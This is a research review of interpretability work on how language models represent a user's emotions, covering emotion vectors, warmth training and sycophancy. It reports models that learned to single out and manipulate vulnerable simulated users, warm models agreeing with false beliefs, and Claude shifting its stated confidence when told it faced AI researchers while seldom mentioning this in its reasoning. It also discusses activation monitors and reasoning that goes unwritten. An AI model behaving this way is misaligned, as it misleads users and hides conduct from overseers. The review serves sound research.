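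### Turning activations into text

With the methods so far, someone has to decide what to ask about. Holmov and colleagues had to fix their list of attributes in advance, and Transluce's decoder can answer open questions, but someone still has to ask them. A newer group of tools describes the activations without anyone specifying an attribute.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents natural language autoencoders for Anthropic's Claude models. In each, one language model receives an activation vector *h* and writes a description of it. A second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector, producing *ĥ*. Training minimizes the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². The second model can't restore important information that the description leaves out, so training favors informative descriptions.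 After training, the rebuilt vectors accounted for 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals. The descriptions included user traits that could be inferred from context, such as gender and occupation.

These descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, it replied in Russian to a message involving suicide and self-harm, which could have left someone in crisis with an answer they couldn't read. The descriptions referred to the user as a native Russian speaker well before the reply began, and even before the message mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't fix the problem. The researchers suspected the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the answer in the original language. The model had apparently learned to look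 for signs of a user's "real" language. Few people would have thought to include that in a list of attributes to test.

But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the descriptions with the texts the model had been reading and found a substantial rate of false claims, which didn't fall with training. Claims about a text's general theme were correct more often than claims about details. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records might name a source that the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred across several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Comparison with the text can't verify claims about what the model believes, so the researchers tested those by other means, including steering.

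Other tools limit what the description can contain. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trains an encoder to reduce activations to a short list of concepts, and a decoder to answer questions about the model's behaviour from that list alone, so a person can see which concepts an answer could have used. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which uses a single linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. It presents the work as preliminary, but reports that the new lens finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

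Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it riskier to monitor only what they write. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

This pattern of errors in the descriptions is a problem for measuring what the model believes about a user's emotions. The tools are best at identifying themes, such as fear, and a description is more likely to be wrong about something more specific, such as whether the novelist feels the fear or it only appears in the chapter.

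## Telling the user's emotion apart from the assistant's and the conversation's

When a frightened person writes to a chatbot and gets a calm answer, the conversation contains both fear and calm. The mood probe in the August study only partly separated the user's emotion from the tone of the conversation.

The most detailed attempt to tell these emotions apart is the April 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues. They mainly studied how emotion concepts affect Claude's own behaviour, including its sycophancy, but several of their experiments help show whose emotion a reading refers to.

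### Building the emotion vectors

For each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", Claude wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice. This produced 205,200 stories. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through what characters did, said and thought.

The researchers then ran the stories back through Claude and averaged the activations in each one from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. Averaging over all the stories for emotion *e* gives a vector *mₑ*. From this they subtracted *m̄*, the average over all the emotions:

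vₑ = mₑ − m̄

The subtraction removes what all the stories have in common. It should also remove most of the effect of topic, since the stories for every emotion cover the same 100 topics.

The vectors still responded to some things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded Claude's activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the directions *p₁*, *p₂* and so on along which these varied most, keeping enough of them to account for half the variation. They then removed those directions from each emotion vector:

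v′ₑ = vₑ − Σₖ (vₑ · pₖ) pₖ

For example, if an emotion vector is (3, 4) and neutral text varies along (1, 0), the cleaned vector is (0, 4). To read an emotion in a new text, they measured how closely the activations align with the cleaned vector, usually at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The result is a similarity, not a probability, so no particular value means "this user is afraid".

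As a check, they compared the 171 vectors with one another. The main direction of variation runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and the next separates serene states from angry or playful ones. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an older study, positions along these directions correlated with the ratings of valence at 0.81 and arousal at 0.66.

Sofroniew and colleagues treat this as a sanity check and expect that much simpler models of word meaning would show a similar structure. The correlations also concern emotion words rather than people, so Claude can represent "furious" as higher in arousal than "annoyed" and still misjudge how worked up a particular user is, as Claude Opus 4.8 often did in the diary study.

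### Emotions that a message implies

The next test used twelve messages that imply an emotion without naming it. In the one closest to the landlord message, the user has been out of work for 18 months, has no savings left and has just received an eviction notice. The intended emotion was "desperate". The vector for each emotion generally gave its highest reading on a message intended to imply that emotion.

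But the "loving" vector also rose on all twelve messages, including one from someone whose coworker had stolen credit for their work. The researchers took their readings at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the reply begins. A high reading for "sad" there, after a message about a dead dog, could reflect the user's grief or the sympathetic reply Claude is about to write.

### The Tylenol prompts

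To check that the vectors weren't just responding to words, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages in which only a number changes, such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". Tylenol is a brand of paracetamol, which is dangerous in overdose, and the "afraid" reading rose with the dose.

In a second Tylenol message, the user feels "really great", has no pain left and wants help getting more. One version gives the dose as 1,000 mg, which is safe, and the other as 8,000 mg, which could kill. In early layers, the readings for the two versions did not clearly differ. In later layers, the "terrified" reading was higher for the larger dose, even on the user's own words, and the gap was widest at the colon before the assistant's reply.

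The user expresses no terror in either version, so if the vector tracked the feeling the user reports, changing the dose should make no difference. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that, on the user's words, the vector reflects the model's assessment of the situation. They think that at the colon it also reflects preparation for a worried reply.

It is less clear that the "terrified" vector represents terror. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the method can't distinguish representations of emotions from representations of the situations that go with them. Stories about terrified people are mostly about people in danger, so averaging them might produce a vector for danger. The paper is mainly about Claude's own supposed emotions, but the argument applies equally well to the user's. In the Tylenol message, where the level of danger differs from the level of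 fear expressed, the vector's activation matches the danger.

Stated feelings do have some effect. When a user said they were not feeling an emotion, its vector dropped to near zero in the later layers, but it stayed high when a user said they were. So the vectors probably respond to both the feeling and the circumstances, and in the Tylenol message the circumstances had the stronger effect. A fairer test of the danger explanation would also include the opposite case, such as someone terrified of a harmless spider. If the "terrified" vector stayed low in that case, "danger" would be a better name for it.

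The fear reading rises for a cheerful user who has taken an overdose, which may be useful to someone monitoring a chatbot. But it would be wrong to record that user as terrified.

### The user's last words and the start of the reply

To separate the user's emotion from the assistant's, the researchers wrote eight messages that a good reply should answer in a different tone from the user's. In one, the user says AI makes them nervous. In another, the user has put their entire retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended. They compared the readings at the full stop near the end of each message with those at the colon before the reply.

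The two sets of readings correlated at only 0.11, so the readings at the colon don't simply repeat the emotion in the user's message. "Loving" rose at the colon for all eight messages, whatever emotion the user had expressed.

The researchers then had Claude write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the readings over them. These averages had a correlation of 0.87 with readings at the colon and 0.59 with readings at the end of the user's message. Squaring the correlations shows that readings at the colon account for about 76% of the variation in the reply's readings, and those at the end of the user's message for about 35%. Readings at the colon therefore mainly predict the tone of the reply.

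Eight messages is a small sample, and some of the 0.87 may come from vectors like "loving" that are high before and during almost any reply. The three correlations are also consistent with each other only if the two positions together predict the reply almost perfectly, which is unlikely. The researchers may have calculated them over different sets of readings, so it is safer to compare the 0.87 with the 0.59 than to compare either with the 0.11.

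The difference between positions matters because the colon is a convenient place to put a probe. It comes after everything the user has written and looks the same in every conversation. But a reading there also depends on how the developer trained the assistant. Training Claude as an assistant moved its readings at the colon towards "brooding" and "gloomy" and away from "playful" and "exuberant". A company that treated these readings as its users' moods might wrongly conclude after a model update that its users had become sadder.

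A vector that is high in both the user's message and the assistant's reply may mean different things in each. The "desperate" vector was extremely active on a message from a hypothetical user planning suicide that night, and it stayed active through Claude's reply, most strongly where Claude urged the user to get help. Its activity on the message plausibly reflects the user's state, while Sofroniew and colleagues think its activity during the reply tracks the urgency of the situation.

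### How long an emotion stays active

The vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the current phrase or the one coming next. The researchers call them "local" for this reason.

In one test, a user says their ten-year marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words either way. Early layers differed mainly at "hard" and "good". Later layers kept some of the difference through the party description, and "happy" was much higher at the colon when the marriage was going well. So an emotional remark can affect how Claude processes the next sentence, even a cheerful one.

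Another test used 16 scenarios in which two people feel different emotions. When the text later referred back to one of them, activation for that person's emotion rose again in the later layers, while activation for the other person's stayed low. This is some of the study's best evidence that Claude connects an emotion to the right person. However, the scenarios named both emotions explicitly. Llama 3.1 8B often failed to work out who felt what in EmoBench's harder scenarios, where it had to infer the emotion.

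### The present speaker and the other speaker

If the vectors follow the current phrase, Claude needs some other way to represent that the user is angry while the assistant is talking. To look for one, Sofroniew and colleagues used dialogues between a person and an AI, with an emotion chosen at random for each. For every emotion, they calculated four vectors, depending on whose emotion it was and whose words Claude was processing:

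| | While processing the user's words | While processing the assistant's words |
|---|---|---|
| User's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two present-speaker vectors for an emotion were very similar, and so were the two other-speaker vectors. But the present-speaker vectors were nearly orthogonal to the other-speaker vectors. Claude seems to have separate directions for "the person speaking is angry" and "the person they are talking to is angry".

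Neither direction is specific to the user or the assistant, since the researchers got much the same vectors when they relabelled the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2". The original vectors from the stories resemble the present-speaker ones, so they are a poor choice for tracking a user's emotion during the assistant's reply.

*From Encoding to Generation* found that in 77% of examples, activations matched the direction for the user's emotion less closely during the reply than during the message. This might be because Llama also represents the other speaker's emotion along a separate direction, which a direction learned from users' messages would miss. But no one has looked for other-speaker vectors in that model.

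The researchers tested the other-speaker vectors by adding them to Claude's activations while it answered "Hi, Claude." The other-speaker vector for "afraid" made Claude tell the user they were safe, and the one for "angry" made it apologise. By contrast, the present-speaker vector for "afraid" made Claude plead for help.

These examples suggest that Claude can use the vectors to respond to a user's apparent emotion. But they are single replies, and some make little sense. For example, the other-speaker vector for "surprised" produced a welcome to a luxury car dealership.

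The other-speaker vectors also seem to include a reaction to the emotion. The one for "angry" most resembles the present-speaker vectors for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", and the one for "nervous" resembles "impatient" and "grumpy". In general, other-speaker vectors for high-arousal emotions resemble present-speaker vectors for calmer ones, and vice versa (r = −0.47), as if one speaker were compensating for the other. This is only a resemblance between vectors, and it could partly come from how Claude wrote the dialogues. Still, an other-speaker reading may combine what Claude assumes about the user with how it is about to respond.

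### The search for a lasting emotional state

A person who gets bad news in the morning may still be sad at lunch while discussing something else. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a similarly lasting representation of a speaker's emotion that they could read at any token. They trained a probe to recognise 15 emotions in dialogues that began by describing how one character felt. The character's later words did not always show that emotion.

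| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion | 71% |
| Hides it behind another emotion | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story in which characters feel something else | 76% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 83% |

These results are well above the 6.7% expected from guessing. The fourth row resembles the case of the calm novelist with a terrifying chapter. But on ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content, and scores were very low overall. The researchers concluded that the probe may have learned quirks of its training data.

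The results in the table may reflect this problem, because it would be odd for emotions to be easier to read when people hide them. In most conditions, a model wrote the character's words after being told the real emotion, so it could have left clues in the wording. For the neutral topics, the researchers used existing dialogues and added only the description at the start. Accuracy fell to 39%, still well above guessing, so some information from the description probably reached the later tokens. But the description explicitly names the emotion, much like the stated cues that misled probes in Holmov and colleagues' tests.

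The failed search doesn't prove that Claude has no lasting representation of a user's emotion. One could exist in a form that a linear probe can't read, or Claude may not need one.

### Recalling an emotion through attention

A language model can look back at earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. Each token produces a vector called a key and another called a value, which the model stores. A later token produces a query *q*, and the model compares it with the key *kⱼ* of each earlier token *j*. The better the match, the larger the weight *aⱼ* on that token's value *uⱼ*. Leaving out a scaling factor:

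aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ)

output = Σⱼ aⱼuⱼ

The attention weights add up to 1, and the output becomes part of the later token's activations. If a tenant says early on that they are terrified of losing the flat and later asks about fonts, the weights on those early words may be close to zero. A subsequent question about signing the lease may produce a query that matches those words and brings information about the fear back into the activations.

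Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that Claude keeps track of emotions in this way. Their test with two people fits this idea, because a person's emotion reappeared when the text mentioned that person again. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Llama's extra attention to emotional words while replying was strongest in middle layers near those where emotion was easiest to read. Neither study blocked this attention to see whether the emotion disappeared. The informal experiment that did block attention tested a user's factual beliefs, not emotions.

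A model computes keys and values from the activations at earlier tokens, so it can retrieve information about an emotion only if those activations contained it. A monitor could therefore read the emotion from the activations at each user message as it arrives and store the result.

### Emotions that people hide

The dialogues about hidden emotions didn't reveal a lasting state, but the researchers used them to compute another kind of vector. In one dialogue, Cameron has been passed over for promotion and desperately needs the money for medical bills, but tells a coworker that these things work out how they're supposed to. The researchers averaged Claude's activations on lines like this, using 100 dialogues for each of 210 pairs of real and displayed emotions.

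The resulting vectors barely resemble the ordinary ones for the same emotions. The anger vector activates when people say "I am not angry" or "it's okay" in situations where they might well be angry. Sofroniew and colleagues call these "emotion deflection" vectors because they seem to represent an emotion that the context implies but the speaker doesn't express. Adding the fear vector to the activations made a character facing a death threat insist, "I'm not afraid of anything."

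These vectors could be useful for chatbots, since people often leave out negative feelings when they write. But a high reading wouldn't show that a user is hiding something, because the characters' real emotions were part of the script, while a real user who writes "it's okay" might mean it. The vectors for positive emotions were hard to interpret. Deflection vectors also responded to some very positive messages, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The vectors also aren't specific to users. When a user insulted Claude, the anger deflection vector became active during Claude's own calm reply.

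### Replications on open models

Anthropic released neither the code nor the stories, so other researchers had to rebuild the method from its description. The table compares their results with Anthropic's.

| Study | Model | Valence *r* | Arousal *r* | Implied emotions identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 | Most (no count given) |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0 of 12 |
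| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 | Not tested |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 | Not tested |
| Hong | Llama 3.1 8B | Not reported | Not reported | 9 of 12 |

Valence replicates well, but arousal depends on which model wrote the stories. The arousal figures from van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, are for stories written by Gemma. With stories written by Apertus, they fell to 0.17 and 0.21. The best layer also varied between models. In Gemma-4-E4B, valence was clearest less than halfway through the model and then nearly vanished, while in Apertus it appeared only in the second half. Reading valence two-thirds of the way through the model, as with Claude, would therefore be a mistake in some models.

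*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) used the same procedure for all twelve small models it compared. Hollowell cites work by Jeong showing that differences in implementation can nearly eliminate agreement between such studies.

The Tylenol result has also replicated in one open model. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, found that the "afraid" reading rose with the dose in the back-pain message. Across six such messages and four emotions, 19 of 24 trends went in the expected direction, when chance would give about 12. The readings can't be cosine similarities, as Hong describes them, because some are as high as 2.0 and a cosine can't exceed 1. The directions of the trends are probably still valid, but their sizes can't be compared with Claude's. Steering replicated less well, as emotions that increased Claude's preference for an activity slightly reduced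 Llama's.

Hollowell's score of 0 out of 12 arose partly because some vectors gave high readings on every message and outranked the right one. After Hollowell subtracted each vector's average across the messages, the right emotion was among the top 15 of 171 for all twelve. Hollowell treats this as a clue rather than a finding because the correction came after the original test had failed. This result and the "loving" readings in Claude both suggest that each vector's reading should be compared with its own usual level.

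Hollowell's other results show that the vectors usually find emotional passages, but that the token with the highest reading in a passage is a poor guide to where the emotion is. For 53% of the vectors, the highest reading in a large collection of documents fell on a number, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a word like "the". Many of these were digits in labels that replaced people's names. Random directions had their highest reading on such tokens even more often (66%), so the vectors do favour meaningful words.

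The vectors for everyday distress also gave the readings that were hardest to distinguish from those on ordinary text. On stories about the matching emotion, readings for "upset", "unhappy", "hurt" and "troubled" averaged less than 1.2 standard deviations above ordinary text, compared with 3.9 for "playful". If readings on ordinary text follow a bell curve, more than a tenth of them would be higher than the average for an "upset" story.

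None of these replications covered the speaker vectors, the deflection vectors or the search for a lasting state, so the findings most relevant to whose emotion a model represents still come from a single model.

### Harm to the assistant and suffering in the user

Claude's speaker vectors represent the assistant like any other speaker, but Sofroniew and colleagues couldn't rule out other representations that are specific to the assistant. *The Pain Axis* (2026) looked for a direction associated with pain in 25 language models and found that the direction responded more to harm aimed at the model than to a user's suffering. Word embeddings didn't reproduce this difference, because the two kinds of message use similar words.

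The difference might have come from grammar, since people write "you" when they insult a chatbot and "I" when they describe their own pain. To test this, the study had users aim the same insults and harsh criticism at themselves. This cut the response's rise above neutral messages by about half, and the response was lower in at least 22 of the 25 models for every category. The remaining half of the rise doesn't depend on who the target is.

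This means that a company looking for suffering users could find that a direction labelled "pain" activates more strongly when someone insults the chatbot than when someone is in despair. It is not evidence that the models feel pain.

### Reading the landlord message

Nobody has published readings for a message as understated as the landlord message. The eviction message reveals far more, and its writer also says they don't know what to do anymore. But the experiments on Claude suggest what a high fear reading might mean, depending on the vector and where it is read.

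| Vector | Where | What a high reading for "afraid" would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Story or present speaker | The tenant's message | The tenant sounds afraid, or the situation looks threatening |
| Story or present speaker | The colon before the reply | The reply will sound alarmed or concerned |
| Other speaker | The assistant's own words to the tenant | Claude is responding to the tenant as someone afraid |
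| Deflection | The tenant's message | The context implies fear that the tenant doesn't express |

The email itself causes a further difficulty because the assistant writes it in the tenant's voice, so the "present speaker" is arguably the tenant. If the email pleads for two more weeks, a vector for desperation may respond to the pleading even when the tenant is relaxed. When Sofroniew and colleagues ran some of their vectors on transcripts from Claude's training, most of the high readings came from emotional text that the task called for, such as role-play, or from material Claude was reading. Readings from the email would therefore be poor evidence of the tenant's mood. Readings from any sentence the assistant addresses to the tenant before the email would be better evidence.

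A version of the Tylenol test could separate the tenant's feelings from their circumstances. It would use four messages, each combining a bank balance of £90 or £9,000 with a statement that the tenant is calm or frightened about the move. If the present-speaker reading for "afraid" changed with the balance but not with the stated feeling, it would be tracking the threat of eviction. If the other-speaker reading at the start of the reply changed with the stated feeling at either balance, that would be much better evidence that Claude attributes the fear to the tenant.

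## Testing whether a user's apparent emotion changes the model's answers

A chatbot could represent the tenant's fear accurately and still write the same email it would have written for a calm tenant. Researchers can test whether the fear affects the email by changing the wording of the tenant's message or the model's activations.

A wording test keeps the request the same and changes how the user seems to feel. For example, researchers might ask a model whether the Earth is flat, then ask again after "I'm feeling down about everything lately", and compare how often it gets the answer wrong:

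wording effect = P(error | sad version) − P(error | neutral version)

A steering test keeps the text the same and pushes the activations *h* along a direction *v* that is supposed to represent the user's sadness. The comparison is with an equally strong push in a random direction *r*:

steering effect = P(error | h + αv) − P(error | h + αr)

Wording tests work on any chatbot, including those whose activations are secret, and they measure something that could happen to a real user. But an added sentence also makes the message longer, and it may reveal something about the user's circumstances or make the user sound younger or more female. If the answers change, the test can't show whether the model inferred the user's feelings or just reacted to the words.

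Steering tests avoid that problem because the words never change. But *v* may represent something other than the user's sadness, such as a sad topic or a gentle reply. Strong steering can also have effects that no real message would.

The two tests can be combined. Researchers would send the sad version but reset the activations along *v* to their value *c* in the neutral version:

h′ = h + (c − v · h)v

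Here *v* has length 1. If the reading is 5 for the sad version and 2 for the neutral version, the edit subtracts 3 along *v* and changes nothing else. If the extra errors disappear, sadness was affecting the answers through that direction. Nobody seems to have used this method to test whether a user's emotion affects factual accuracy.

### Emotional wording and ordinary models

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put short emotional openings such as "I feel like crying over this mess" before questions from six standard tests, ranging from school maths to medical exams. For most models and questions, accuracy barely changed. On the medical questions, "I am extremely sad" had little more effect than "I am sad", and openings written by graduate students gave much the same results as those written by GPT-4o. The effects varied most on questions about social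 situations, but in no consistent direction.

On the maths questions, no emotional opening lowered the score of any of the four models tested by more than 1.8 percentage points. Paraphrasing the question lowered scores by between 1.3 and 7.8 points. Without a neutral paraphrase for comparison, it's impossible to tell how much of that drop came from the emotion rather than the rewriting.

*The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (2026) also found small effects, using questions from a sycophancy test. Human-written angry additions to the questions changed accuracy by about 0.1%, and encouraging ones changed it by 2.2%.

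But a small average change in accuracy can hide many changed answers because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, small gains and losses often cancel. If a user's apparent sadness turned 4% of a model's answers from right to wrong and another 4% from wrong to right, its accuracy would stay the same even though 8% of its answers had changed.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) report an exception in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They built a test called EMOFACT from 1,664 questions, adding sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks before or after each one. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering the question.

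However, the same model's score on school maths rose by 11 points when users sounded emotional. Distress is unlikely to help with arithmetic, so the extra text probably affected the score regardless of its emotion. EMOFACT compares emotional questions with bare ones and doesn't test neutral remarks of the same length, so some of the drop on medical questions may also come from the added text rather than the emotion.

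### Models trained to be warm

Emotional wording can affect a model's answers much more after a developer changes the model's manner. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing the facts. They trained five models on these replies, then compared each warm model with its original on 1,625 questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

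The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tasks. Warmth training raised the probability of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average. When users expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. The gap shrank to 5.24 points when users expressed admiration for the model, and did not change significantly when they expressed anger or happiness.

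The warm models were also more sycophantic. When users stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when users also expressed an emotion. The increase of 10 to 30 points reported in the abstract fits the worst-affected models and conditions better than it fits the average.

A growing gap could mean that a user's sadness makes warm models less accurate, makes the original models more accurate, or both. The study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), has the results needed to distinguish these possibilities. The table shows error rates on questions that don't include a wrong belief.

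| Model | Original, plain question | Original, sad user | Warm, plain question | Warm, sad user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 29.3% | 28.9% | 29.5% | 41.9% |
| Llama 70B | 21.5% | 21.5% | 26.3% | 32.9% |
| Qwen 32B | 17.3% | 18.4% | 27.0% | 39.3% |
| Mistral Small | 17.0% | 18.3% | 32.1% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o | 8.2% | 9.3% | 12.2% | 11.6% |

Sadness changed the original models' error rates by at most 1.3 points, which is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' findings. It raised errors by 7 to 12 points in three of the five warm models and lowered them in the other two. So the study shows that warmth training can make chatbots less accurate with sad users, though the effect varies a lot between models. It doesn't show that chatbots in general are less accurate with sad users.

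Llama 8B is the most worrying case. Its warm version made almost exactly as many errors as the original on plain questions, so a developer who tested only plain questions would have found nothing wrong.

The difference between sadness and anger is harder to interpret because the openings contained more than the user's emotion. One sad opening included "I'm doubting myself", which invites reassurance. In one angry opening, the user complained about having to correct three major mistakes, which if anything invites care with the facts.

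Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls to check that warmth was responsible:

- The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and maths, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in errors from 7.43 points to 6.99.
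- Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold, concise style did about as well as the originals or better. The results ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer.
- Asking three of the models to be warm, without any training, had smaller and less consistent effects. In the preprint, Llama 70B's answers to plain questions became 4.4 points more accurate.

The cold models are the strongest of these controls because they show that not all training on these conversations does the same damage. But coldness might improve accuracy, for example by making answers more direct, and that could hide damage caused by the training.

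### The dispute about the cause

Shi and colleagues argue that the missing control is a model trained on the original replies, with their tone unchanged. They rebuilt the training data with 15,870 conversations and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on three of the question sets that both studies used.

| Model | Training | Misconceptions | Trivia | Medicine |
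|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No change of tone | −9 | −2 | −2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Warm | −9 | −6 | −3 |
| Qwen3 8B | No change of tone | −9 | −5 | −3 |
| Qwen3 8B | Warm | −6 | −9 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | No change of tone | −3 | −14 | −10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Warm | −2 | −5 | −9 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points without a change of tone and 5.9 points with warmth, so warmth can't explain most of the loss for these models and this data. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to the mismatch between long, chatty conversations and short factual questions. When they trained on 4,803 examples chosen to match the tests, warm replies reduced accuracy much less.

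This is a good objection, but it doesn't settle the matter. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models were mostly much larger and were trained on about a tenth as many conversations, which may be why training harmed them so little. Shi and colleagues' own results also give some reason to worry about warmth. One of their tests measured whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. The models trained on matched examples scored worse in all three cases when every reply was warm than when the tone suited the task. Llama lost 23 points with uniform warmth and 8 with a varied tone.

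The reply also provides little evidence about sadness. Shi and colleagues didn't give emotional questions to the models they had trained on the rebuilt conversations, so their results don't show whether a model trained without a change of tone would also do worse with sad users. They did test the warm Llama trained on matched examples. Emotional remarks lowered its trivia score by 5 points and the untrained model's by 4, so it was hardly more sensitive to them. But those figures are averages over four emotions, so they could hide an effect of sadness alone.

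Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training makes models easier to trick into producing harmful content, but Ibrahim and colleagues found similar refusal rates with and without it. Cheung and Yang's remedy is to train on warm, calming replies to disagreeable users, which suggests that the choice of examples matters at least as much as the tone.

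### Steering towards agreement or harshness

Sofroniew and colleagues used steering to examine more directly how warmth and agreement are connected inside a model. They added their emotion vectors to Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations while it replied to people who made implausible claims, then scored the replies for sycophancy and unnecessary harshness.

Adding the vectors for "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the replies more sycophantic, while subtracting them made the replies less sycophantic but harsher. Adding the vectors for "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made the replies harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy.

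In one example, a user said their paintings predicted the future and they were now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude politely explained that people remember coincidences and forget misses, and it suggested sealing a dated painting as a test. With "loving" added, it called the paintings a "profound gift" and encouraged the user to paint happier things. With "loving" subtracted, it made much the same argument as it had without steering, but more bluntly. With "calm" subtracted, it swore at the user, said they were having a breakdown and told them in capitals to see a psychiatrist.

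Steering along these directions therefore involves a trade-off between agreeableness and harshness. Other ways of changing a model may not have this trade-off, since Claude's unsteered reply was both polite and correct. To reduce sycophancy, a developer would probably do better to train the model to disagree politely than to steer against the "loving" direction.

The experiment suggests how a user's emotion could change Claude's answers, but it doesn't test this, because the vectors represent emotion concepts in general and mostly seem to have changed Claude's own tone. In the earlier tests, the "loving" vector rose just before Claude's reply to every emotional message. If a sad message activates "loving", and "loving" makes Claude more agreeable, then sad users could get more agreement than others. There is some evidence for each step but none for both together. Researchers could test the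 whole chain by sending sad messages that contain a false belief and resetting "loving" to its neutral level.

### Users' approval and longer conversations

Training on users' approval can also lead a model to treat some users differently from others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The study was about vulnerability to manipulation, not sadness or distress, but it shows that an average over all users can hide a serious problem. Ibrahim and colleagues have since shown that learning a warmer style can make a model less accurate with some users, even without any training on approval.

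Most of these tests use a single message, so they would miss changes that build up over a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in activation space linked to a model's usual character as an assistant, and finds that models can drift away from that character in some natural conversations, including ones with emotionally vulnerable users. This is a reason to test long conversations too. However, conversations with vulnerable users also differ from those about code in topic and style, so the drift alone doesn't show that the user's emotion caused it.

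### Inferring something without using it

A model can also infer something about a user and hardly use it. The clearest examples concern income. In August 2026, an informal follow-up to the emoji study tested GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 with two imaginary users. One mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and the other mentioned double shifts and trouble heating their apartment. Both then asked the same salary question.

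Gemini advised the first user to expect about $147,500 and the second about $145,000. When asked afterwards, it estimated that the first user currently earned $800,000 to $1 million and the second about $85,000. Its advice therefore differed by about 2%, although its income estimates differed roughly tenfold. Claude showed a similar pattern, while GPT-5.6 declined to estimate an income but listed the cues it had detected.

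The models gave salary advice before anyone asked about the user's income, so they may have inferred the income only when asked, rather than inferring it earlier and ignoring it in their advice. Examining their activations during the salary answer could help distinguish these possibilities.

The same models did adjust their answers to other requests. They tended to recommend romance when a request for a book was cheerful and included an emoji, and science fiction and thrillers when it was blunt. Small open models changed even their salary advice. When the experimenter steered three of them to treat the user as richer, the salaries they recommended rose by 141%. The results don't show why the larger models behave differently, though training against discrimination is a plausible explanation. If models respond to emotion in the same way, a sad user might get a gentler film recommendation but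 the same dosage advice.

Conversely, a model's answers can depend on who the user is even when the user's identity doesn't appear in its written reasoning. In an August 2026 Transluce study, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues told Claude models that they were talking to one of 280 people, including well-known AI researchers, celebrities and members of the public. The tasks were unrelated to the user's identity. In one, Claude chose what it would do in a dilemma and stated how confident it was that it would actually act that way.

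Claude's stated confidence was 1.4 points lower on average with well-known AI researchers than with members of the public. It was 5 points lower with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. Yet a recognisable user came up in the reasoning in only 118 of 14,066 trials. Zhong and colleagues could see only summaries of the Claude Sonnet models' reasoning, which might omit such mentions. But two other models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, also changed their answers, and they mentioned the user in under 2% of cases.

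Neither study is about emotion, but they show that researchers have to compare a model's answers with and without signs of distress to find out whether the distress changes them. A model may correctly describe a user as distressed and still give the same answer, or it may give a different answer without ever mentioning the distress.

### A test with one factual question

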